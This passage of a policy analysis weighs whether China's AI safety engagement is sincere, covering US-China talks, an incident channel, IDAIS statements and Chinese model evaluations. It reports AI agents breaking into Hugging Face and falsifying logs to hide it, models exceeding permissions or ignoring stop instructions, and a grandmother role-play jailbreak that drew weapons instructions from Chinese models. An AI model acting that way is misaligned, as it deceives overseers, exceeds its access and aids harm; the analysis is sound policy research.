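McGuire's diagnosis is stronger than his remedy. If Chinese strategists believe that Moscow weakened itself by making concessions to Washington, a China that had fallen further behind might be even less willing to bargain. The Cuban example also suggests that rivals reach agreements because of a shared fright, not because one side is far ahead. McGuire says nobody could verify an agreement now. He expects China to keep one later because superior American models would help detect cheating, but he does not explain how they would do so.

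### Geneva and the nuclear pledge, 2024

The Biden administration had to persuade China to hold the first talks. Julian Gewirtz, then senior director for China on the National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the idea "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls and did not want to discuss safety during a technological race. They agreed when they realised that other countries expected the two strongest powers to show leadership, and that the talks would require little of them.

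That supports the sceptics' point about standing. It is harder to reconcile with McGuire's statement that Beijing has "long sought" a safety dialogue. He may mean a later period, but if Beijing had seen the talks as a good source of American technology, it should not have needed much persuading.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to McGuire, the Americans sent leading technical experts to explain which risks the countries shared, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about controls on AI chips. Singer gives much the same account and concludes that the two governments had expected different conversations.

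The Geneva meeting is the best single piece of evidence for the tactical view, though both descriptions of it come from Americans. China may have sent diplomats simply because it had no national safety institute at the time and foreign ministries often lead a first official meeting on a new subject. That would not explain the diplomats' interest in chips.

Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats the leaders' November 2024 agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control as a result of the Geneva talks. McGuire calls the agreement sensible and important, but doubts that it could be a model for harder ones. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because he can think of no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

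The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. The new American administration did not want the talks either, so the sceptics can't count this gap as a Chinese refusal. Gewirtz says Vice-President Vance and other senior officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Gewirtz attributes Washington's change of mind to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding unknown flaws in software. Anthropic began briefing the government about it roughly a month before the Beijing summit. Officials who had dismissed dangerous AI as a distant possibility now had an example of it. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the Americans seemed to be the ones pushing to discuss AI safety in Beijing, though he had no inside information.

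Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments, but gave no details of its scope. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors" (a term that covers terrorists and criminals). Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

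Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. He met Vice-Premier He Lifeng on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September and called their discussions on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry described the talks as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site udn, says Bessent and He Lifeng co-chaired the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting major AI incidents.

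McGuire had recommended talks about safety alone, but the two governments put AI into the forum where they bargain over tariffs and assigned it to their chief economic negotiators. This arrangement makes it easier to link safety to chips. Washington accepted it too, so it is weak evidence of Beijing's motives in particular.

Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at the end of a three-day summit, and both governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. They agreed to set up the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which would meet again by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. On 28 September, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important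 pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

The White House also announced that both sides would now refer to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI" in its own statement. The two governments mean the same thing, but their published accounts differ even on what to call it.

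### Shenzhen and the session due in November

Chinese officials said little about the next step. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. This would bring the dialogue close to the work of the AI safety institutes. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

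Six days later, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit. According to the Chinese account published by Global Times (2026), Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always stays under human control.

Bessent was more specific the next day, saying on American television that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Beijing confirmed this, the agreement would go significantly beyond the nuclear pledge, and McGuire would have been wrong to call nuclear weapons a unique case.

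But no written statement from the meeting includes the pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

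| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| The channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology (September) | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | Humans must take part in major military decisions, according to Bessent | AI must always remain under human control; no mention of military limits |

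The dialogue was due to be held separately. According to udn, the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing the session through the trade consultations. It is unclear whether the session took place. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had, who led it or what it produced, so it is not yet evidence for or against any theory of China's engagement.

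By then the two countries were arguing about other issues, including US rules on remote computing and advanced chips. On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using those rules to suppress Chinese AI, the Hong Kong outlet HK01 reported. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia.

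### What an incident channel needs

The most practical result of the talks is the agreement to create a channel, but so far it is only an agreement. Two recent incidents show why both governments might want one. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and then falsified logs to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. VOA, which describes both cases, also asked several specialists what a channel between Washington and Beijing would require.

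Suppose that an agent run by a Chinese company enters an American hospital's network on a Saturday night and shuts down its patient records, and that nobody at the company intended this. For Beijing to warn Washington in time, four things have to be in place:

- **A definition of an incident.** Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which would include the hospital. It might leave out the theft of a model, which does no immediate damage but could matter more in the long run. His colleague Melanie Sisson would distinguish accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI.
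- **A duty to report at home.** The company will probably notice the problem before any official does. Paul Triolo says both countries would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. TC260's guide to AI emergencies asks Chinese companies to do this, but it isn't binding.
- **A threshold for telling the other side.** Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. If officials set the threshold too low, they would bury each other in minor reports. If they set it too high, the hospital might hear nothing.
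- **A named contact.** Someone has to answer on a Saturday night, understand the technical details and be able to reach people with authority. Triolo thinks each government would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in an existing safety institution. Sisson adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

Neither government has published any of this. Bessent has said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

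Even with a well-organised channel, neither side could be sure the other was telling the truth. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either capital could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A government that had planned the attack on the hospital could also use the channel to call it an accident. Officials would need to provide evidence, such as the agent's logs or instructions, and sharing these could reveal how the model works or which weaknesses it had exploited.

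The sceptics' worry that China will learn American secrets matters most in practice here. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. China faces the same risk, since American intelligence would be just as interested in a Chinese company's logs. The governments could reduce the risk to both sides by agreeing in advance on a short message that gives the time, the affected systems and the steps to stop the agent, but leaves out how the model got in.

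### Talks without relief on chips

Beijing stayed interested in AI safety cooperation after Washington tightened the controls, at least at the level of the two presidents. If it took part only in return for concessions, it should have lost interest. The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new chip rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But Xi still met Trump three days after the rule, greeted him at the airport with a hug, and endorsed closer work on AI safety.

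A sceptic can reply that China stayed in the hope of stopping the next restriction. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, takes roughly this view in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She calls Trump "Xi's best option" and thinks Beijing badly needs to stop the spiral of new controls. The meeting also covered trade, drugs and Taiwan, so China had many reasons to attend that were unrelated to AI. Its conduct in Shenzhen therefore weakens the claim that China talks only when it gets something, but Beijing may keep talking because it still hopes to gain something.

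Beijing further complicated the picture by holding up purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington had approved them. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power, while security officials feared becoming dependent on American technology. In November Bessent still noted a "paucity of orders".

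If China's main purpose were to get American chips, it would presumably have bought the H200s on offer. The H200 may not have been good enough, since Nvidia had better chips that China could not buy, and Beijing may care more about the equipment it needs to make its own. If so, "chips for safety" is less attractive to China too, because Beijing is reluctant to buy the chips Washington is most willing to sell, and American officials are unlikely to give up the technology it wants most.

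### China's own reasons to talk

Lee offers a motive for China's engagement that does not depend on concessions. Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Then they began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecoms, logistics and other infrastructure remained exposed. That gives China good reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis. This self-interest could support a lasting agreement because China would benefit from the channel itself.

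It is unclear how far this concern has spread among Chinese officials. Some people told Sheehan that parts of the bureaucracy regarded Mythos as just another cyber problem, while others said officials seemed "pretty shook". When he asked people involved in the 2025 edition of TC260's Framework about extreme risks, they said the subject was on the agenda but they had not decided what to think about it. Officials who are still undecided may well send diplomats to a technical meeting without any hidden plan.

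Sheehan also tentatively suggested why the two governments might talk past each other. American specialists often describe AI risk in terms of foreign terrorists with biological weapons, and he thinks Chinese officials worry less about such groups than about the United States. Gewirtz disagreed. He considers the Communist Party unusually preoccupied with worst cases, and attributes its calm about biological misuse to assumptions about how much AI adds to existing dangers. The disagreement matters because Bessent had presented non-state actors as the main subject of the talks. If Sheehan is right, China has less interest in that agenda than Washington assumes, whereas Gewirtz's explanation implies that better evidence about what AI models can do might be enough to change Chinese minds.

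Chinese foreign policy experts have mostly proposed modest measures. Around the May summit, Concordia AI collected several of their articles, which do not represent government policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and proposed technical exchanges on testing, exercises based on AI emergencies, and ways to communicate about incidents. She warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to bring other nuclear powers into the 2024 pledge and make it more detailed.

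Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on incident reporting and red-teaming, but with conditions that McGuire would recognize. She wrote that China would not let the United States bring it "passively" into frameworks that Washington alone had defined. She also objected to using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Since even a Chinese advocate of cooperation considers some export controls part of the subject, it would be difficult to keep them out of the dialogue altogether.

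The exchange on testing that Bessent expects would be a harder test of China's motives than the incident channel. Sheehan points out that learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability may also help a developer build it. He still thinks the two sides could share fairly general information. He argues that the United States would benefit, because Chinese laboratories test much less for extreme risks than American ones and their models could harm people anywhere. Singer suggests that testers could discuss how to organise a red team but should not reveal specialised biological knowledge or the prompts that get sensitive data out of a model. The sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now if Chinese delegates kept asking for information beyond these limits. If China instead sent technical staff who accepted the limits and did not raise chips, that would suggest the Geneva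 meeting was a poor guide to its motives.

### Washington's mixed motives

A suspicious analyst in Beijing could argue that American engagement is tactical too. Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, but his department and the National Security Council also directed and wrote the November chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In an interview on his return from Shenzhen, he described the military pledge as a major achievement and said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. McGuire recommends this combination of talks and pressure and would see no contradiction in it, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to wonder whether the talks are meant to make the pressure easier to accept.

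Trump's position is unclear. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, which he called "almost completely good", but added that "we have to watch it". Yet Fox News reported, according to Mint, that he had discussed AI with Xi and that both leaders wanted regulations. He may accept some rules at home or between the two countries and reject only global ones, but he has not said so explicitly. Since the Chinese government wants the United Nations to lead on AI, his opposition to global rules would limit what the two countries could agree on even if Beijing's concern about safety were entirely sincere.

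McGuire has come to see some value in talking. After the September summit, he told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence between them. He also thought its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. Chan, who is less sceptical, also considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump is more willing to approve the talks because he is confident in the American lead.

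## What China does when scientific cooperation is open to it

Talks between governments are a poor test of China's interest in safety science, because chips, tariffs and Taiwan are usually on the agenda too. But since 2023 Chinese scientists and institutions have had several opportunities to work with foreign specialists on AI safety alone. The four explanations for China's absence from the Network imply different responses to these opportunities.

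| Explanation | Meetings and reports by scientists | An official joint test of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| China has no single body to send | Many institutions take part, each for itself | A slow or unclear answer until Beijing puts one body in charge |
| China was shut out | Chinese institutions take part when asked | China accepts |
| China prefers bodies open to every state | Experts take part, but the state mainly backs UN efforts | China declines unless any country can join |
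| China's engagement is tactical | Experts take part to gain standing and learn about foreign work | China accepts if it would learn more than it reveals |

All four explanations predict that Chinese scientists will attend meetings. Their predictions differ on how a Chinese official body would respond if a foreign institute asked it for something harder to give, such as unpublished test results or access to a model. Most of the best-known cases involve easier forms of cooperation, like attending meetings.

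### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit led to a regular scientific review of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. The British institute, which coordinates the Network, provides part of the review's secretariat, so the project brings Chinese experts into contact with it.

More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated experts to the advisory panel. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* names Zeng Yi, the professor who runs Beijing-AISI, as China's nominee. Choosing an academic was not unusual, as Brazil, Chile and India did the same, though Britain chose a ministry's chief scientific adviser and the United States chose a Commerce Department lawyer. The 2026 edition lists China, but not the United States, among the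 nominating countries.

The Chinese government nominated Zeng, but he could not commit it to anything. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report does not necessarily represent any government's views. Two other prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, were senior advisers.

The new edition concentrates on frontier risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, whereas the previous one also covered bias, privacy and copyright. This change brought the report's list of risks closer to the British institute's and further from TC260's, but China stayed on the panel.

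The report summarises existing research, so participants did not have to provide a model or unpublished results. Eighteen companies reviewed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None was Chinese, and it is unclear whether the organisers invited any Chinese companies.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese scientists helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao and Zhang convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from AI companies.

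Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have signed stronger statements than the Chinese government has. In Beijing in March 2024, they called for a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power or deceive their creators. They also wanted to ban systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The IDAIS website lists Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research among the signatories. Six months later, in Venice, the scientists urged states to encourage AI safety institutes and research on verification, according to a summary of the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

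The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. According to dates given by Concordia AI, it ended the day before WAIC opened. Two founding members of CnAISDA, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, helped host it. Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen attended, as did Russell and Geoffrey Hinton.

The Shanghai statement dealt with deception. The scientists pointed to growing evidence that some existing AI systems can undermine their developers' attempts to control them, and tend to do so. They made three requests:

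- Governments should require developers to evaluate advanced models rigorously, attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release.
- Countries should agree on "red lines", actions that AI must never take, and on ways to verify compliance. An international body would coordinate the standards.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe from the start, so that developers do not have to add protections later.

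The participants then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The organisers did not name the officials or report their response, though after the 2024 Beijing meeting they had written that officials were enthusiastic about the proposed red lines.

None of the Chinese participants signed on behalf of the state, although two were close to it: Fu, a former vice-minister, and Zhou, who now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. The scientists exchanged knowledge by discussing case studies of deceptive models, but they produced a statement rather than a shared test.

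Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. Yao, Zhang and the other signatories warned that people with very little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They asked states to work together to prevent both. If Matt Sheehan is right that Chinese officials worry less about terrorists than about the United States, some of China's leading scientists disagree with their government about which danger is most urgent.

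Chinese and European experts have a similar unofficial forum. Tsinghua's CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four meetings on AI and international security in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore, a member of the Network, has held two conferences to identify the most important problems in AI safety research. The first, in April 2025, drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Xue and Zhang were on the planning committee for the resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Other Chinese contributors, from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, worked alongside staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes. The list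 of contributors did not include CAICT or the large Chinese developers.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists two people from CAICT and employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei among its contributors. The British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes were represented, as in 2025. Neither year's list includes anyone from the American institute.

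All the contributors, including the British and Japanese staff, took part as individuals, so the disclaimer saying so does not show that Chinese institutions were especially cautious. The involvement of CAICT employees still matters because CAICT is a state testing body and they helped with the same document as their counterparts in the Network.

The organisers looked for research that competitors have good reason to share. Song and colleagues give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share aviation safety information. They suggest that AI developers could likewise share some methods for evaluating risks, setting thresholds and verifying safety claims.

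By 2026 the list of priorities was more specific and included tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. The contributors also wanted developers of open-weight models to find out before release how dangerous a model becomes if someone retrains it to cause harm. This would particularly affect Chinese companies, which release many of the leading open-weight models.

The 2026 conference also produced a companion report on AI agents, which draws on information from leading developers about how they manage agents. Its ten principles include giving an agent only the permissions it needs, making its identity traceable and ensuring that people can interrupt it. Chinese regulators want much the same safeguards. Exchanging working practices is more useful to testers than another declaration, but it reveals much less than sharing unpublished test results or giving outsiders access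 to a model. Bengio and colleagues describe the conference's main text as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

Chinese institutions also seem willing to work outside universal forums, as they have at Singapore's conferences. CAICT staff were among the contributors to the 2026 text, who came from just 13 countries. Chinese experts serve in a personal capacity on the UN's scientific panel too, so the breadth of a forum seems to make little difference to how they participate.

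### The World Internet Conference reports

In two further projects, a China-based organisation invited the foreign contributors. The World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, runs the AI safety programme that Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh lead. The programme's contributors include Chinese technology companies, CAICT staff, and academics from Britain, Germany and Brazil. No institute in the Network is listed as a contributor to either report.

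The first report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), is close to official Chinese policy. It proposes a global system centred on the United Nations. It also criticises some countries for using export controls and technological blockades to gain an advantage, which it argues leaves less room for cooperation on safety.

In the more technical November 2026 report, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assess how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of frontier AI, using public information available on 31 August 2026. They divide preparedness into six dimensions and 22 indicators, based on 130 yes-or-no questions. Each country gets one of five grades on each indicator, from S (the highest) to D. They treat S or A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements" and do not rank countries overall.

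| Dimension | Assessments graded S or A | Weakest indicator | Countries graded S or A on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources for governance and oversight of the government's own AI use | 7 of 24 |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registration, auditing and detection of unusual behaviour | 6 of 24 |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border information sharing and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
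| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Control over how AI systems are deployed | 5 of 24 |
| Accountability | 27% | Governance of data, supply chains and open models | 5 of 24 |

Governments have thus made more progress in setting up institutions than in checking what AI developers do. But the grades measure published evidence, not the quality of the work. A country can get an A for adversarial testing if its institutions have published attacks on particular models and evaluations of complete systems or agents, even if the tests are poor and no law requires them.

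The report gives a country an S for international participation only if, among other things, it belongs to a specialist body on AI safety or governance and takes part in joint evaluations. The researchers use the Network's membership list and announcements as sources for both. This criterion is surprising from a China-based organisation because China is outside the Network, but the researchers evidently regard the Network's work as useful.

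Their proposals for coordinated testing would suit the Network well. Countries would first exchange methods and evaluate models together, and might later accept each other's results. They would agree on test conditions and how to present scores, build shared sets of test questions, and attack models together under controlled conditions. Evaluators would report a model's capabilities separately from the risk that remains with its safeguards on.

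For verification, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest three levels:

- Reviewers check a company's safety promises against its records.
- Testers examine whether the model behaves as the company claims.
- Technical tools provide evidence that does not depend on the company's word. A chip might produce a tamper-resistant record of the software it runs, or an auditor might confirm a fact about a system without seeing confidential data.

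The public record would name the assessor and state the test's scope, the remaining risks and a review date. If a company fixed a problem, testers would check the model again.

These proposals do not commit the Chinese government, because the report represents no country's position. The researchers drew on published results, including tests by Beijing-AISI in which some models exceeded their permissions or ignored human instructions to stop. Foreign specialists can use such published results without an agreement between governments. But the report contains no new joint test, and none of the contributing companies offered one of its models for joint testing.

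### Scientists and official bodies

Chinese scientists have founded dialogues, hosted foreign colleagues and helped write research agendas on deception and loss of control, which is strong evidence that they are willing to take part. Some hold senior posts in state-backed institutions, so the authorities presumably knew about this work and accepted it. China had no trouble finding qualified people, so the lack of a single national body does not seem to have hindered this kind of cooperation.

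Official bodies have done less. Beijing nominated an expert to the International AI Safety Report, and CAICT staff contributed in Singapore. In these projects, no Chinese ministry or regulator signed in its own name, exchanged unpublished results with a foreign institute or arranged access to a model. But the projects did not require any of this, so its absence is not a refusal. The main difference from Britain and Japan is that their officials can also take part in the Network's joint tests, while China has only occasional arrangements such as BAAI's red-teaming work with Singapore.

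This record is consistent with both the tactical view and the view that China was shut out. Signing a statement requires little of a country and can improve its reputation. But published reviews and research priorities are unlikely to reveal American secrets, so a wish to acquire technology cannot explain much of the participation.

An invitation to a joint test would be far more informative if both the offer and the answer became public. If the British institute offered CAICT a modest test that export controls allow, using published questions and an open-weight model, neither export law nor confidentiality would give CAICT a good reason to refuse.

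Any conditions in Beijing's reply would matter as much as a yes or no. A request to hold the test under the United Nations would suggest a very different motive from a demand for access to an unreleased American model. The invitation could also come from the Chinese side, since Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh have already proposed joint testing. If CAICT made a specific offer and the British institute turned it down, the claim that China is shut out would be much stronger. Timing would matter too, because a refusal just after new American chip controls might reflect anger about the controls rather than an objection to testing.

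## Whether stated concern changes what regulators and developers do

A Chinese institution gives up very little by signing a scientists' statement, so a signature is weak evidence of how seriously China takes catastrophic risk. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. A company might delay a release, deliberately weaken a product, or use computing power for safety while its competitors use theirs for performance. A regulator might hold back a model that the country's industry wants to sell. Chinese developers made a few such sacrifices in 2026, but there is still no public example of a Chinese regulator doing so.

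### The case that the concern is sincere

In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, collected statements by Chinese leaders and experts as evidence that China wants to coordinate on the dangers of AI. It quotes Xi Jinping, who told WAIC that month that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to press "the stop button at critical moments".

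DigiChina's *Forum* calls Xi's remark his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. It adds that Chinese leaders may still not share the international safety community's concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

Almost everything on MIRI's list is a statement, apart from a few agreements such as the 2024 nuclear pledge. The statements have been consistent for several years, and Chinese officials take direction from what Xi says in public. But a government that only wanted to look responsible would make the same statements.

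Concordia AI's evidence is more useful because much of it concerns institutions. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that a November 2025 government white paper on arms control called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". The white paper was apparently the first policy document directly from the central government to do so, but its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber threats did not mention AI. Around the same time, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the State Council should have the legal power to suspend development of AI systems that threaten human survival. He acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law at all.

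Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ on how to frame and rank them, according to The Standard. He may well be right about the experts, but the sceptics' argument is mostly about people outside that group.

### The case that development comes first

In late 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project responded to a *Nature* article that presented China as the world leader in AI governance. He objected to what Chinese officials mean by safety and also to the safeguards on Chinese models. With an old trick, asking the model to play a grandmother, he got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. OpenAI had closed this loophole long before, and it terminated his team's accounts after one attempt.

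Colville did not explain how he judged the anthrax instructions to be accurate, and inaccurate ones would be much less dangerous. Still, the result counts against the view that close regulation has made Chinese models safe. The same companies work hard to stop their models from discussing forbidden political subjects, so they evidently know how to restrict a model when the authorities insist.

He also argued that economic goals tend to take priority when they conflict with safety. As evidence, he cited an official commentary on version 2.0 of TC260's Framework, which presented the document as a way to gain international trust and help Chinese AI expand abroad. But according to The Standard, a second commentary, on the cyberspace regulator's website, explained the new principle on loss of control as a guard against threats to human survival. The drafters could easily have had both purposes.

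Visitors to WAIC in 2026 heard much that supports the sceptics. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and find the existing rules burdensome. They rarely treat loss of control as a priority, and regulators still concentrate on content (Graylin and colleagues). Several people told him that American chip controls make safety worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will skimp on safety work. This is plausible for research that needs a lot of computing power, but it is a poor reason to skip basic tests, which need far less than training does.

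DeepSeek is the usual example of a laboratory that skips safety testing. It did not appear to have tested its V3.2 model for safety before releasing it in late 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Chinese rules may not have required such testing. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, has explained that the country's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming. It depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on "timely reporting to the government", according to her interviewers' summary, quoted in ChinAI (2026).

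### What Chinese evaluators test

CAICT has the most established official programme. In February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which added a category for frontier risks that covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse. Concordia AI considers this the most comprehensive revision so far. But the first results, for the first quarter of 2026, covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new frontier risks, and it is unclear when it will test for the rest.

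Companies volunteer for CAICT's safety tests, and CAICT then issues certificates and publishes results, mostly without naming the models. For example, it reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it, without saying which one. Customers therefore usually can't tell which models scored badly, so a bad score does little harm to the developer.

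CAICT's most detailed published work on a dangerous ability is its test of 15 coding models, which gave non-experts working attack code in about a third of attempts. Without any changes, 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, concluded in 2025 that CAICT's benchmark had shrunk to testing for little more than hallucinations, but he has since withdrawn that judgement because he had missed these results.

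The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further on frontier risks. In July 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI for how developers should monitor and manage the risks of frontier models, along with its tests of 18 models. AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory ran tests with Inspect, the British institute's software, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw its choice of risks and methods moving closer to British and American practice.

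The laboratory and two Chinese partners also built PACEbench, a hacking test with several connected machines, uncertain targets and working defences. Seven frontier models managed some simple attacks on a single flaw but did much worse on networks, and none got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded in 2025 that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. By July 2026 that conclusion was already out of date, since Kimi K3 could sometimes complete the British institute's 32-step network attack, although that network has no defenders.

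Concordia AI separately runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which evaluates models independently of their developers. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The indices summarise test results, not real-world events, so the rise does not mean that harm is several times as likely. Still, publishing findings so unwelcome to Chinese developers suggests that Concordia AI is not simply trying to flatter the industry.

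None of these evaluators is known to have stopped a release.

### What American and British testers found

The most thorough public test of a Chinese model's safeguards is American. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed three weeks later. The testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. They rated its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from four months earlier, and well below the strongest American models:

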